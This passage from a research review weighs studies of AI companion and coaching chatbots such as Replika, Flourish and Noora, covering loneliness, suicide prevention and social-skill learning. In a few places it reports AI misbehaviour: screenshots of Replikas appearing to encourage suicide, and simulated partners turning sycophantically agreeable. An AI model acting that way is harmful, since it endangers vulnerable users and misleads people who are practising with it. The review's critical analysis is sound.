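A student could have several outcomes. In all, 63.3% of students reported at least one and 36.7% reported none. Of the 637 who reported at least one, 272 reported only the first outcome, a companion they liked talking to. The other 365, or 36% of the sample, reported something more, so the 63.3% figure overstates the share of students whom Replika helped to change.

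The third outcome is the closest to learning. One student, for example, felt more able to handle stress in a relationship "because of Replika's advice". Maples and colleagues describe these changes as more "demonstrable" than the other outcomes, but the study did not verify them.

Of the interviewees, 89% learned something, but only 23.6% of the students reported a positive change. Part of the difference must come from the definitions, since the interviewers counted insights and new knowledge as well as changes in behaviour. The method probably mattered too. In an hour of conversation, an interviewer can ask directly about outcomes and follow up a vague answer. A student typing into an optional box may leave out a real benefit, or may never have thought of one. The results of the 2019 survey of 66 users were closer to those of the student survey, with 34.8% saying that Replika had made no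 difference to them or that they were not sure.

The findings on human relationships also depend on the method. The table compares the interviews with the survey and separately shows the 30 students who credited Replika with preventing a suicide attempt.

| Effect on human relationships | 27 interviewees | 30 students who credited Replika | Other 976 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | 44% | 37% | 23% |
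| Displacement | 11% | 13% | 8% |
| Both | 33% | no separate figure | no separate figure |
| No clear change, or not reported | 11% | 50% | 69% |

In the main group, 69% of the students reported neither displacement nor stimulation, but some may have experienced an effect without mentioning it. The interviews suggest that longer answers might have revealed more. Including people who described both effects, 44% of the interviewees reported some displacement, compared with 8% of the students. One interviewee said Replika had "replaced a lot of my friends". Others had told Replika their darker thoughts first and were slowly beginning to share them with close friends, so they experienced both displacement and stimulation.

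Complaints were rare in the survey. One student felt "dependent on Replika on my mental health", two disliked its sexual conversations, and five said the price of upgrades could make its support unaffordable. Maples and colleagues found no clear pattern of harm but thought such cases might matter for mental health in the long run. More students would probably have complained if the survey had asked about dependence, which is not among the subjects the researchers list for its open questions. When Manoli and colleagues interviewed Replika and ChatGPT users at length in 2025, about a third described negative consequences, including shame about their relationship with an AI.

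### Thirty reports of prevented suicide

Thirty students wrote that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide, though the survey had not asked about this. One said that Replika had "almost certainly" been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life" at least once.

These 30 students were no lonelier than the rest and felt about as well supported, but 23% mentioned feelings of depression, compared with 6% of the others. They tended to be younger and were more likely to describe therapeutic conversations and positive life changes, and to see Replika as human-like. Twenty-six of them reported at least one other benefit.

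Maples and colleagues thought that the low pressure of talking to Replika might have made it easier for these students to disclose their thoughts. Replika also automatically refers users to a crisis line, so in some cases the help may have come mainly from a person on the telephone. One of the 27 interviewees had a similar experience. Replika detected that the user was not doing well and sent a link to counselling, and the user concluded, "I should probably go and try counseling again." A simple script that sent a link could have had the same effect without any companionship.

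The students also can't know what would have happened without the app. Most people who have suicidal thoughts never attempt suicide, and someone who got through a terrible night may credit whatever was with them. The reports are still valuable because each student described their own crisis without being prompted. They are strong evidence that some people felt Replika kept them alive, but much weaker evidence of how often it did.

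The 3% figure is also not a success rate, because the survey did not count how many students had been suicidal while using Replika, how many of those got no help from it, or how many it made worse. 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?* found screenshots on Reddit in which Replikas appeared to encourage suicide. Those posts are anecdotes too, and people choose what to post. But students harmed by the app would have been less likely to keep using it and answer its email, and any who had died could not have answered.

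Much of this caution was missing from public accounts of the results. Carbonaro (2024) wrote in the Euronews article *AI chatbot Replika helped students avoid suicide* that chatbots "have been found to help" struggling students avoid suicide. According to 404 Media, Kuyda talked about the findings on podcasts while promoting the app.

The researchers were only partly independent of Replika. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) disclosed in *Author Correction* that a Stanford institute had funded the work with a seed grant. But they reached participants through Replika, and 404 Media found a Reddit post in which a user shared the company's invitation to "an amazing study about humans and artificial intelligence". Maples was also chief executive of a company that makes educational AI. An invitation in that tone will appeal most to people who already like the product, though none of this makes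 the students' answers false.

### From reports to learning

Self-selection affected both studies at two points. Participants had to stay with Replika for more than a month and then accept an invitation to talk about it. The first step alone can distort the results. Suppose 1,000 students try a companion and it helps 200 of them. After a month, all 200 are still using it, along with 100 of the 800 it did not help. A survey of these 300 users would find that two-thirds had benefited, although it helped only one in five of the students who tried it.

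Nobody knows how many Replika users had left by late 2021, but people do leave companion apps in large numbers. In *Living with AI Companions*, 108 of the 439 Character.AI users who answered the follow-up survey had stopped using the app. Those who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to stay. Leaving doesn't always mean the app failed. One woman in the Stanford interviews had relied on Replika during a severe trauma and stopped when she found a new group of people to support her. A survey limited to current users would also miss her, though she may be the strongest example in either study of a companion app helping someone.

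The lack of a control group matters just as much. Students mature, settle into courses and make friends whether or not they have a chatbot. By late 2021 many universities had also returned to in-person teaching after the pandemic closures, which gave their students another reason to feel more confident with people than a year earlier.

A later study with comparison groups, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), had less favorable results. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues identified Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika community. They matched 1,984 of these people with Reddit users who had similar histories but posted in communities about assistants such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants, or about neither. They then used software to look for language typical of various states of mind.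 Signs of loneliness and suicidal thoughts increased more among the Replika users than in any of the three comparison groups.

The study doesn't show that Replika caused the increase. People may join a Replika forum when their lives are getting worse, and matching them on earlier posts would not reveal that. The second year also seems to include their posts in the Replika forums, where loneliness is a common topic. For some of them, that year also included the upheaval over Luka's restrictions in 2023. But the study does show that some users can describe Replika with gratitude while a larger group shows worrying changes.

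Sometimes the same person reports both better habits and withdrawal from other people. Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of companion apps in 2025. One woman, aged between 18 and 24, had told Replika about her bad decisions, and it advised her to take time over them. She realised that she had always rushed, and felt that the advice had helped her "change for the better". This is as clear a report of coaching as any in the Stanford studies. A survey limited to what she had learned would have recorded only this benefit, but she also said that she no longer saw the need for friends, because "Replika is enough for me", and that her attempts to put human contact first ended with her alone in bed, chatting with Replika.

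Finally, neither Stanford study tested a skill, which matters more for some claims than for others. People can report fairly reliably whether they now drive in town. Their reports of having become more empathetic are less reliable, since an unempathetic person may not notice the problem and an agreeable chatbot is unlikely to point it out.

The researchers acknowledged much of this. The interview team called its sample small and self-selecting and warned that the patterns it found might not hold for other users. Maples and colleagues wrote that, because of selection bias and possible contrary evidence, the positive findings needed more study before anyone concluded whether such apps work. They could not tell whether loneliness had led the students to Replika.

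The Stanford researchers still had a reasonable case for taking the reports seriously. Most of the students were young and on low incomes, and few could easily have paid for therapy. According to North American figures cited by Maples and colleagues, only 20% of students sought counselling in 2019. The students in the study were already talking to Replika, some of them about things they found hard to tell anyone else, so even a modest benefit could reach many people who would otherwise get no help. This argument depends on the benefit being real, which would take an experiment to test. Yuan and colleagues considered it neither practical nor ethical to assign people to a companion at random, but other researchers have done so with Replika.

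## Two trials over several weeks: Replika and the student app Flourish

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested how Replika affects people's social lives. The two Princeton University researchers recruited 183 adults, aged 18 to 72, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They randomly assigned each person either to chat with Replika or to play the New York Times word games Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword. Both groups had to spend at least 10 minutes a day on their task for 21 days.

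The word games were a demanding comparison because, like Replika, they involve typing alone at a screen, offer something new each day, reward regular use and advertise a subscription. Any benefit from a pleasant daily routine should therefore have appeared in both groups. The researchers gave the Replika group no topics or exercises, so they were testing ordinary companionship and any advice the app offered. They also asked participants not to reveal sensitive or identifying details, which may have made some conversations shallower than usual. The study came out in October 2025, before Luka rebuilt the app.

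People in long studies often skip the task, so the researchers had participants take a time-stamped screenshot at the start and end of each session and upload the pictures every week. Guingrich inspected them within 12 hours. Anyone who completed the task on fewer than four days in a week risked losing their place, and a full week earned a $10 bonus on top of the basic $110 for the study. Both groups averaged 6.6 days a week, which reflects the checks and the money more than the appeal of either task. The analysis covers only the 155 people who finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games.

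### No detectable change in social health

Participants completed surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21. The surveys included an 18-question social health scale, which covered topics such as friendships, spare time and belonging, and the UCLA loneliness scale. From day 7, participants also rated how much their daily task had helped or harmed their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends.

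The two groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures, so three weeks of Replika produced no clear sign of either stimulation or displacement. However, with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

Replika users did report wanting company more than the word-game players did on days 7 and 14. On three questions about wanting someone to talk to, support or company "right now", they averaged 1.95 and 1.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, while the players averaged 1.46 and 1.49. By day 21 there was no significant difference. A stronger wish for company might lead someone to ring a friend, or it might mean that the chats had left them wanting something Replika could not give. The surveys did not count calls or meetings, so they can't distinguish between the two.

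### The seven hypotheses

Guingrich and Graziano had registered seven hypotheses in advance, most of them about anthropomorphism. That focus came from their earlier survey, *Chatbots as Social Companions* (2023), which covered 82 Replika users and 135 non-users. In both groups, people who saw the chatbot as more conscious and humanlike also saw it as better for a user's social life, although the non-users were only imagining having one.

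The researchers measured anthropomorphism with 22 questions, such as whether Replika could feel pain or was conscious of itself. The correlations in the table measure how closely two rankings of the participants agreed, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Lonelier people would anthropomorphize Replika more | Not supported (correlation 0.03) |
| People who wanted company more would anthropomorphize it more | Supported (0.40) |
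| People who anthropomorphized it more would report a larger effect on their social lives | Supported (0.52) |
| People who anthropomorphized it more would show larger changes in social health | Not supported |
| Anthropomorphism would link the desire for company to the reported effect | Supported |
| Psychologically vulnerable people would report a larger effect | Not supported |
| Replika would be no more habit-forming than the word games | Partly supported (more people kept up the games) |

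Only the last of these hypotheses compares the two groups. Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Of the Replika users, 14 (22%) had kept using the app after the trial and six were still using it. Of the word-game players, 40 (62%) had kept playing and 26 were still playing. Most people paid to try Replika evidently found it easy to stop using. This is somewhat reassuring about dependence, but people who seek out a companion themselves may find it much harder to stop.

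The result for vulnerable people offers only limited reassurance. The researchers split the Replika group into 31 more vulnerable people and 47 less vulnerable ones, based on loneliness, social health, self-esteem, neuroticism and mental health conditions. These subgroups are too small to rule out a moderate difference. The trial was also unlikely to detect a rare but serious harm, which might not occur at all among 31 people in three weeks.

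### Why the mediation result is weaker

Guingrich and Graziano put the most emphasis on their fifth hypothesis, which is that people who wanted company would anthropomorphize Replika more, and that seeing it as humanlike would make it affect their social lives more. A mediation analysis checks whether data fit a chain of effects like this one.

The estimated strength of the first link was 0.54, and that of the second was 0.30. Their product, 0.16, is the indirect effect, which was a little over half of the total association between wanting company and reporting a social effect. The 95% confidence interval for the indirect effect was wide, from 0.03 to 0.33.

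Random assignment does not make this result more reliable, because it determined only who got Replika, not who wanted company or believed the chatbot had feelings. The result comes from differences among the 78 people who all had Replika, so it has the same weakness as an ordinary survey. Someone who enjoyed the chats might rate Replika as both more humanlike and more helpful, or might start to see it as humanlike only after it had helped.

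Some people in the word-game group anthropomorphized the games, and the link between doing so and reporting a social effect was 0.31, almost exactly the same as for Replika. Attributing a mind to a game like Wordle seems unlikely to have changed anyone's friendships. Some people probably just use the ends of rating scales more freely, which would raise their scores because this measure counted any answer far from neutral, good or bad, as a large effect.

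That can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers took account of whether the effect was good or bad, people who anthropomorphized Replika more reported better effects, with a correlation of 0.71 on day 21, compared with a non-significant 0.16 for the games. But both of these measures are people's opinions about Replika. People who anthropomorphized it more did no better or worse on the social health scale, which covered their lives without mentioning the chatbot.

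A mediation analysis is somewhat stronger when researchers assign the treatment at random and measure the mediator before the outcome. Zhao and colleagues, who took AI assistants away from ChatGPT users, measured how much time people spent socializing after one week and how lonely they were after two. Socializing more seemed to account for part of the fall in loneliness. The researchers rightly called the analysis exploratory, because they had not assigned anyone to socialize more, and a cheerful week could have made people both more sociable and less lonely.

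De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, suggests, based on the Replika result, that carry-over to human relationships "requires viewing the chatbot as humanlike". That claim goes beyond the evidence, which is only a correlation among people who all used the same app.

### Sunnie's design and coaching loop

De Freitas, who teaches at Harvard Business School, also co-authored a trial of Flourish, an app designed to coach. The app came out in 2024 and is made by Flourish Science, a company legally committed to a public purpose. Its chatbot, Sunnie, appears as a sun. The company now describes Sunnie on the App Store as a mental health companion, "habit coach, and accountability buddy".

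*I Like Sunnie More Than I Expected!* (Wu, Cachia and colleagues, 2024) sets out three principles behind an early version. The first was to make Sunnie moderately humanlike. Sunnie has a friendly personality and uses emojis, and the screen shows that "Sunnie is typing", but the designers avoided a human face, a gender or a profession. They were wary of the uncanny valley, the unease people can feel when something looks almost human. The second principle was to base conversations on psychological research but use everyday language. The third was to make each part of the design serve the user's well-being.

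By the time of the trial, the company described its approach as STAR, short for science-based, timely, action-oriented and real-life-focused. The last two matter most for coaching. Sunnie is supposed to get users to act instead of only talking about their feelings, and to encourage contact with other people.

Suppose Mina, the student who dreads telling her father she wants to leave engineering, opens Flourish one evening. The session starts with a check-in, where she rates her mood on a five-point scale, picks a word such as "overwhelmed" and writes down what made her feel that way.

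Sunnie then starts a conversation based on what she entered. It is instructed to begin with understanding and compassion, then ask questions and offer relevant psychology. It might help Mina name her fear more precisely, or question her belief that her father will never forgive her.

Sunnie then suggests an activity, which Mina can accept or decline. It might suggest that she send a note to the aunt she has been neglecting. The 2024 version had eight activities, four of which involved another person: sending a thank-you note, giving a compliment, having a meaningful conversation and sharing an old photo. The others included writing down three good things about the day and taking a walk to find a new sight, sound and smell.

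When she finishes, Flourish gives her a badge and adds to her streak. At the end of each week, it sends her a report on her moods and the patterns in them, which she can use to decide what to work on next.

This is much closer to a coach's routine than anything in Replika's Quests, some of which reward users for decorating a virtual room. But Flourish also rewards chats and journal entries, so Mina could build a long streak without ever contacting her aunt.

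### The trial at three colleges

In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the app in autumn 2024 with 486 undergraduates at Chapman University, the University of Washington and Foothill College, a community college. About four in five were women. Sunnie ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old.

Survey software randomly assigned the students to get the app or join a waitlist. The app group was told to try to use Flourish at least two days a week, in any way they liked. The waitlist group continued with whatever support their college already offered. All students could earn course credit for completing surveys at the start and after two, four and six weeks.

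The students used the app fairly lightly. To protect their privacy, the researchers asked them to copy their usage figures from the app's activity log instead of collecting the data from the company's servers. The study reports an average of 3.49 days a week, but its two-week figures add up to about 16 days over the six weeks, or 2.6 a week. Only 43% of the students reached the recommended two days a week in every two-week period. The researchers estimated typical use at about 5 to 20 minutes a week.

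The researchers nevertheless counted all participants in their randomly assigned groups, whether or not they used the app. This intention-to-treat analysis prevents the common distortion of comparing only the most diligent app users with the whole control group. At week 6, 74% of one group and 70% of the other completed the survey, so uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the results.

### How large the effects were

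The clearest difference was in positive affect, or pleasant feelings. Students rated from 0 to 4 how well each of nine words, such as "calm", "happy" and "lively", described them, for a maximum score of 36. At week 6, the app group averaged 19.38 and the waitlist group 17.21, a gap of 2.17 points. A student could gain about that much by rating two of the nine words one step higher.

Cachia and colleagues report this gap as d = 0.33, meaning that the difference between the groups' averages (2.17) was about a third of the standard deviation (about 6.6). The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary among students in the same group.

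If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student with the app felt better than about 63% of those without it. If you picked one student at random from each group, the one with the app would have the higher score about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if the app made no difference. An effect of this size would not be noticeable in a single student, but it could be worthwhile across a whole university.

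The table gives average scores at the start and at week 6 for the six main measures on which the two groups' trends differed significantly.

| Measure and range | App group | Waitlist group |
|---|---|---|
| Positive affect (0–36) | 18.93 → 19.38 | 18.48 → 17.21 |
| Loneliness (3–9) | 5.58 → 5.10 | 5.60 → 5.40 |
| Belonging on campus (0–10) | 5.64 → 6.11 | 5.61 → 5.68 |
| Resilience (6–30) | 18.67 → 19.31 | 19.04 → 18.73 |
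| Mindfulness (0–30) | 15.23 → 14.99 | 15.41 → 13.67 |
| Flourishing (8–56) | 44.59 → 44.92 | 44.97 → 44.34 |

The app group was already 0.45 points ahead on positive affect before anyone had used the app. Subtracting that lead from the headline difference leaves 1.72 points, or a d of about 0.26. Roughly three-quarters of this came from a fall in the waitlist group during the term, and the rest from a rise in the app group. Cachia and colleagues distinguish between boosting well-being and buffering it against decline, and the app seems mostly to have buffered positive affect.

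The social effects were smaller. Loneliness fell in both groups, but by 0.28 points more in the app group, on a scale with a six-point range. Belonging rose by 0.40 points more, on a scale from 0 to 10. Students with the app also felt slightly closer to their university, though that difference was not quite statistically significant. The researchers suspect that activities such as expressing gratitude to others contributed to the changes in loneliness and belonging. That is plausible, but they did not record whether students with the app spent more time with other people.

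The trial detected no effect on depression, anxiety, stress or academic self-efficacy (students' confidence in handling their studies). Cachia and colleagues point out that the students used the app only lightly and were not patients, so there may have been little to treat. That explanation fits less well with the results for unpleasant feelings such as sadness, tension and anger, because both groups started at about 13 out of 36, which left plenty of room for improvement. Both groups' scores fell by about half a point. Students with Sunnie felt calmer and happier than the others, but no less sad, tense or angry.

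### Many outcomes and an empty comparison

A study that tests many outcomes may find some differences by luck. Cachia and colleagues tested at least 12 outcomes, not counting subscales, and found differences favouring the app on six. The p-values for those six, which give the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the app had no effect, were all between .02 and .05, just under the usual threshold.

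The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for this problem, limits the share of reported findings that are likely to be false. Zhao and colleagues applied it to many of their own outcomes. Applied to the 12 outcomes here, it raises all six p-values to roughly .08 or .09, so none would remain significant at the 5% level.

The six positive results are not necessarily all flukes. If the app had no effect, 12 tests would produce, on average, fewer than one significant result by chance, and any such result would be as likely to count against the app as for it. Cachia and colleagues also registered their hypotheses in advance and reported the outcomes that did not change. But the six results are not independent, because a student who feels cheerful on the day of the survey may also report more belonging and resilience and less loneliness. The evidence is stronger for a small general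 improvement in how students rated their lives than for any single effect.

The waitlist is a more serious weakness, because the app group got a chatbot, activities, reminders, attention from researchers and a reason to expect improvement all at once. The survey software had described Flourish to these students as a "science-based well-being app", and that description alone may have affected how they felt or what they wrote.

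Cachia and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, but they point to what students wrote when asked what using the app had been like. Without being asked about benefits, 58% described better overall well-being. The chatbot was credited by 22%, the activities by 8% and the weekly reports by 1%. The comments suggest that many students took the app seriously, but people who had improved only because they expected to would probably write much the same. The figures are also weak evidence for the coaching loop as a whole, since nearly three times as many students credited the chatbot as the activities.

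The company's involvement also matters, because Cachia and Xuan Zhao work for Flourish Science and sit on its board, and De Freitas advises it and owns shares. Cachia and colleagues disclose this and state that the three other researchers, who ran recruitment and data collection at the colleges, had no conflicts of interest, and that nobody was paid for the study. They have also published their data and code, so others can rerun the analysis. These are real safeguards, but they can't undo early design choices such as comparing the app with nothing, which is usually the easiest comparison in which to show a benefit.

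An earlier pilot study, *An AI-Powered Positive Psychology App for Student Well-Being* (Holland, Lin and colleagues, 2025), also had company staff among its authors and adds little evidence. The researchers gave the app to 40 community college students for two weeks and compared them with 19 others. Pleasant feelings improved slightly more in the group with the app. However, the researchers randomly assigned eight whole classrooms instead of individual students, so a good week in one or two classes could have produced the difference.

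### Why the trials do not settle whether coaching works

The two trials differ in too many ways to show that Flourish helped because it coached users, or that Replika did not because it only kept them company. For example, the Replika trial compared the chatbot with popular word games such as Wordle, while the Flourish trial compared the app with a waitlist. If Replika and the games both cheered people up a little, the first trial would have found no difference between them. Flourish might also have shown no benefit if it had been compared with word games.

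This is a realistic worry. In the two-week trial of 296 first-year students that UBC Psychology describes, one group wrote a single sentence a day in a journal, and the supportive chatbot was no better than the journal at reducing loneliness. De Freitas objects that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, and forgetting them would be a real handicap for a companion. Even so, if the researchers had compared the chatbot only with a waitlist, they could not have known that writing a sentence a day would do as well.

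The size of the trials may also explain why only the Flourish trial found a significant reduction in loneliness. At week 6, students with Flourish were less lonely than the waitlist group (d of about 0.18). If Replika had reduced loneliness by the same amount, a trial with 77 or 78 people in each group would have detected it only about one time in five, so the two apps could be equally effective.

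The participants were also very different. Guingrich and Graziano studied adults with an average age of 34, while most of the Flourish students were about 20 and starting an academic year, when many are looking for friends, so a suggestion to compliment someone may be easy to follow. One trial lasted three weeks and the other six. The Replika group spent over an hour a week on the task, several times as long as a typical Flourish user. Any of these differences could have affected the results independently of coaching.

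A better trial would test Sunnie's coaching separately from its companionship. The control group could use a plain version that Wu and colleagues had already built, which also recommended activities with a language model but had no character or conversation. They had 38 people use both versions, one on each of two days, in random order. People found both versions more useful than they had expected, and found Sunnie warmer than the plain one.

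The company has registered two more trials, both with better comparisons than a waitlist. In Flourish Science's *Longitudinal Well-Being Study*, a planned trial of 200 students, the control group would receive mental health resources every week and reflect on how to use them. A survey three months after the trial would show whether any benefit lasts. Flourish Science's *Study of Student Flourishing* aims to enroll 2,500 students at 11 sites, and Tundra Space's *A Multi-Institutional Longitudinal Randomized Controlled Trial of Student Well-Being* lists May 2026 as the trial's completion date. The trial compares the app alone, the app used with a friend or relative, and a referral to outside resources. Comparing the first two groups could show whether a human partner makes the app more effective. Neither trial can separate the effect of Sunnie's company from that of its coaching, because every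 student who gets Flourish gets both.

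## Where learning was measured: practice partners and friendly tutors

Luka designed one of its companion apps, Blush, for practice from the start. Blush is a dating simulator in which users swipe through invented profiles, match with the characters they like and chat with them. Luka first released it in December 2022 and relaunched it in June 2023 with more than 1,000 "AI Crushes", according to Gizmodo's *Replika’s New AI App Is Like Tinder but With Sexy Chatbots* (2023). The characters include a bartender called Davin and a comedian called Jacob (Document Journal, 2023).

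The coaching comes from a library of dating articles that Luka prepared with a consulting therapist. According to WhatsYourTech.ca, the articles suggest techniques for users to try on the characters. The character's reply seems to be the main sign of whether a technique has worked.

Luka has made large claims for Blush. In Replika's *Introducing Blush, the AI that Improves Romantic Intimacy* (2023), the company said it designed the app to give people "relationship confidence" and revive their desire to date. Global Dating Insights' *Blush* reports that the app's website promised "stronger and more fulfilling connections in the real world". The App Store's *Blush* page tells users they can flirt "without worrying about being turned down". That may help someone too frightened to start, but it leaves out rejection, which is a large part of dating and the part many people most need to practise.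 According to The Decoder, Blush costs $99 a year, with tokens to pay for dates or racy pictures.

No published study appears to have tested whether Blush users go on more real dates or do better on them. Researchers have measured what people learn from three other practice programs, but none of these is a companion.

### Noora: replying with empathy

Noora is a Stanford chatbot for autistic people who want help responding to other people's good or bad news. It presents a remark, such as "My current job is too stressful", and asks whether the remark is positive, neutral or negative. The user then types or speaks a reply, and a language model judges it. If the user answers "Well mine isn't", Noora explains that this sounds uncaring and shows a better reply, which the researchers wrote in advance. If the reply is good, confetti appears on the screen.

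Koegel, Ponder and colleagues tested Noora in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults* (2025), a randomized trial with 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35. Noora ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4. Half the participants used it for about four weeks, with a target of ten remarks a day, five days a week. The other half joined a waitlist.

Before and after, each participant talked by video for about 20 minutes with a specialist, who made at least five remarks that invited empathy, such as mentioning having woken with a bad headache. "Bummer" counted as an empathetic reply, but "Uh huh" did not. In 28 of the 30 final conversations, the specialist did not know the participant's group.

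The Noora group gave empathetic replies to 17% of the remarks before the trial and 51% after it, while the waitlist group went from 29% to 31%. The researchers and Stanford University's *AI social coach offers support to people with autism* (2025) report an average gain of 38 points for the Noora group, although the averages imply 34. In a conversation with five such remarks, a 34-point gain means one or two more empathetic replies, which the other person might well notice.

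The Noora group started the trial with lower scores, so it had more room to improve, and very low scores on a handful of remarks tend to rise at the next attempt anyway. Because of a technical fault, the researchers replaced the first ten people assigned to Noora with new recruits, so most of the final Noora group may not have come from the original random draw. The waitlist group did no exercises, so a booklet of the same remarks with model answers might have worked too.

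Noora's marking was not perfect either. Two evaluators agreed with its verdicts on 85% of sampled replies. When one participant answered a remark about stress with "Sorry to hear that. Me too", Noora marked the reply wrong for changing the subject, but both evaluators thought it was fine.

*Stanford scientists' AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* (Dolan, 2026) also describes a second study, set in a workplace. Three autistic interns at a hospital began using Noora at different times, and their job coaches tested their responses by mentioning mistakes or stress in ordinary conversation. The first intern responded with empathy about half the time before using Noora, and his scores ranged from 75% to 100% after he started using it. The other two also improved. The staggered starts make coincidence less likely, but three people are too few to show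 how most users would do.

Koegel told Dolan that Noora "was not designed to be a 'friend' replacement". Users can't choose the subject or chat freely, partly because the researchers feared that autistic adults might trust a chatbot too much and become more isolated. The strongest evidence here of a chatbot improving users' conversations with other people comes from a program whose designers deliberately left out companionship.

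### Rehearsal: a partner who argues back

To rehearse a conversation with her father, Mina needs a partner who objects. *Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023) describes one built from GPT-4 and a theory of conflict. The theory distinguishes talk about interests (what each side wants) from appeals to rights (rules and fairness) and uses of power (threats). People who keep to interests are more likely to settle a quarrel, while threats tend to provoke more threats.

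Before each reply, GPT-4 chooses the simulated person's next strategy based on the conversation so far, then estimates how close the quarrel is to being resolved. The user also sees alternative versions of their own message and can explore how the simulated person would have responded to them.

Both steps mattered. When the researchers only told the model to act out a conflict, it became agreeable too quickly, even if the user had offered nothing. This is a form of sycophancy, and it would spoil Mina's rehearsals. A version that estimated how close the quarrel was to being resolved, but did not plan a strategy, hardly softened whatever the user said. With both steps, the simulated person gave way only after several constructive messages.

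The researchers then recruited 40 people through Prolific. Everyone got a four-minute video and a written list of strategies, and a randomly chosen half also practised on three scenarios. The training took at most 25 minutes in total. Each participant then argued by live chat, in a new scenario, with a researcher who did not know which training they had received. Each side sent ten messages.

On average, people who had practised talked about interests 3.0 times, compared with 1.5 times in the other group, and made 2.9 concrete proposals, compared with 1.5. They used threats and other power strategies less often, 1.0 times compared with 2.9. They scored 13.8 out of 20 on a quiz about the strategies, compared with 11.3, but that difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that practice changed people's behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changed their knowledge.

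Self-reported learning would have been misleading here. The people who had practised made about a third as many threats in the quarrel as the others, but in a questionnaire afterwards they described themselves as more forceful and less yielding than the others did. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that practice made them better at noticing their own forcefulness.

The control group went straight from the video and list to the test, so the practice group may have benefited partly from spending longer on the subject. The test also took place in the same session and counted the strategies people used, so it didn't show whether real quarrels ended better. People may also learn a skill without using it. Two people who had practised scored well on the quiz but appealed to interests only once each. One of them explained, "I am stubborn by nature", and had not wanted a rude person to win.

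### What feedback adds to practice

Rehearsal gave users a difficult partner and advice on their messages at the same time. To find out what feedback adds to practice, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) gave 94 novice counsellors the same simulated clients and randomly assigned about half of the counsellors to also get feedback (*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*).

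The session lasted 75 minutes. Each novice had a 10-minute text chat with one client, practised with a second for 20 minutes and then had another 10-minute chat with a third. GPT-4o played all three, following instructions from experienced counsellors to be hesitant and resist advice. For the feedback group, a second model commented on each message during the practice and suggested an alternative if it found something to improve. Nobody received feedback in the final chat until it was over.

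The practice client was a veteran in court-ordered therapy who wanted to see his children again. One novice asked whether his parents had seen his efforts. Without feedback, she might have heard him say no and advised him to write to them, and he would have doubted that it would help. After two or three exchanges like this, she would have learned that advice doesn't work on this man, but she would have had to work out for herself what might.

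In fact she had feedback, which suggested asking him to say more about how he had been trying to show them. She used the suggestion because she felt it "would make the patient think more". To answer, a client has to describe what he has done, and perhaps how it felt when nobody noticed, which gives the counsellor something to respond to with empathy.

Louie and colleagues used software to classify the novices' messages in the first and last chats. The table shows the percentage-point change in each kind of message's share of the total.

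| Kind of message | Practice alone | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 |
| Strong reflection of what the client said | +1.4 | +3.7 |
| Strong question | +2.4 | +6.6 |
| Suggestion that needed improvement | −5.9 | −5.5 |

Empathy fell significantly among novices who only practised, and the 15-point gap between them and the novices who also received feedback was significant too. Louie and colleagues conclude that practice alone is not enough. The evidence is good for empathy but weaker than it looks for questions and reflections. The feedback group improved significantly on both and the practice-only group did not, but the difference between the two groups' changes was small enough to be due to chance.

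The simulated clients' reactions help explain the pattern. The clients resisted suggestions, so both groups learned to make fewer bad ones, but the clients reacted the same way to empathetic and cold messages. People practising with a simulation learn from whatever it reacts to. This is a problem for Replika, which seldom pushed back when Juneja and Lomidze tested it, because a partner that welcomes almost everything gives users little reason to prefer one way of saying something to another.

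Novices who practised without feedback became more confident in their listening and questioning, going from underrating these skills to slightly overrating them relative to their measured performance. The change in confidence did not differ significantly between the groups, so it did not indicate which training had worked better.

The feedback model and the scoring software were both trained on the same collection of expert comments, so a novice who copied the style of the suggestions would tend to score well, whether or not a real client would have felt better understood. The final client was also simulated, and there was no later test. Noora's trial is more convincing in this respect because it ended with a conversation with a person.

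Feedback can also be unpleasant. A participant who received corrections on six of seven messages concluded that "nothing's ever going to be right for this AI". That person was in a paid study and stayed to the end, but users of a companion app can switch to one that corrects them less, which gives companies a reason to limit corrections.

### Does it help to like the tutor?

A friendly bond might make unwelcome correction easier to take. Justine Cassell, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence for a Social World* (2019). By then she had spent two decades building virtual peers, animated children who talk and work with real children. She is interested in rapport, which she describes as a sense of being in sync with someone, whether or not one likes them.

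In one experiment by Cassell's group, children in Pittsburgh worked with a virtual peer on science tasks over five weeks. One version of the peer always spoke mainstream school English. The other discussed the task in African American Vernacular English and switched to school English to rehearse a presentation for the teacher. Children who worked with the second version formed more hypotheses, gave more evidence and drew more conclusions. Cassell attributes this to rapport, which predicted the children's performance better than their own use of dialect did. But the researchers varied the dialect, not the rapport, so the link between rapport and performance may also arise because children feel more in sync with a partner when the work is going well.

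In a study of teenagers tutoring each other in algebra, teasing and insults went with larger learning gains between friends but smaller gains between strangers. Students tutored by strangers learned more when the tutor softened the advice, as in "you kinda might want to add 5 on both sides". A chatbot that behaves like an old friend on the first day could therefore teach less effectively.

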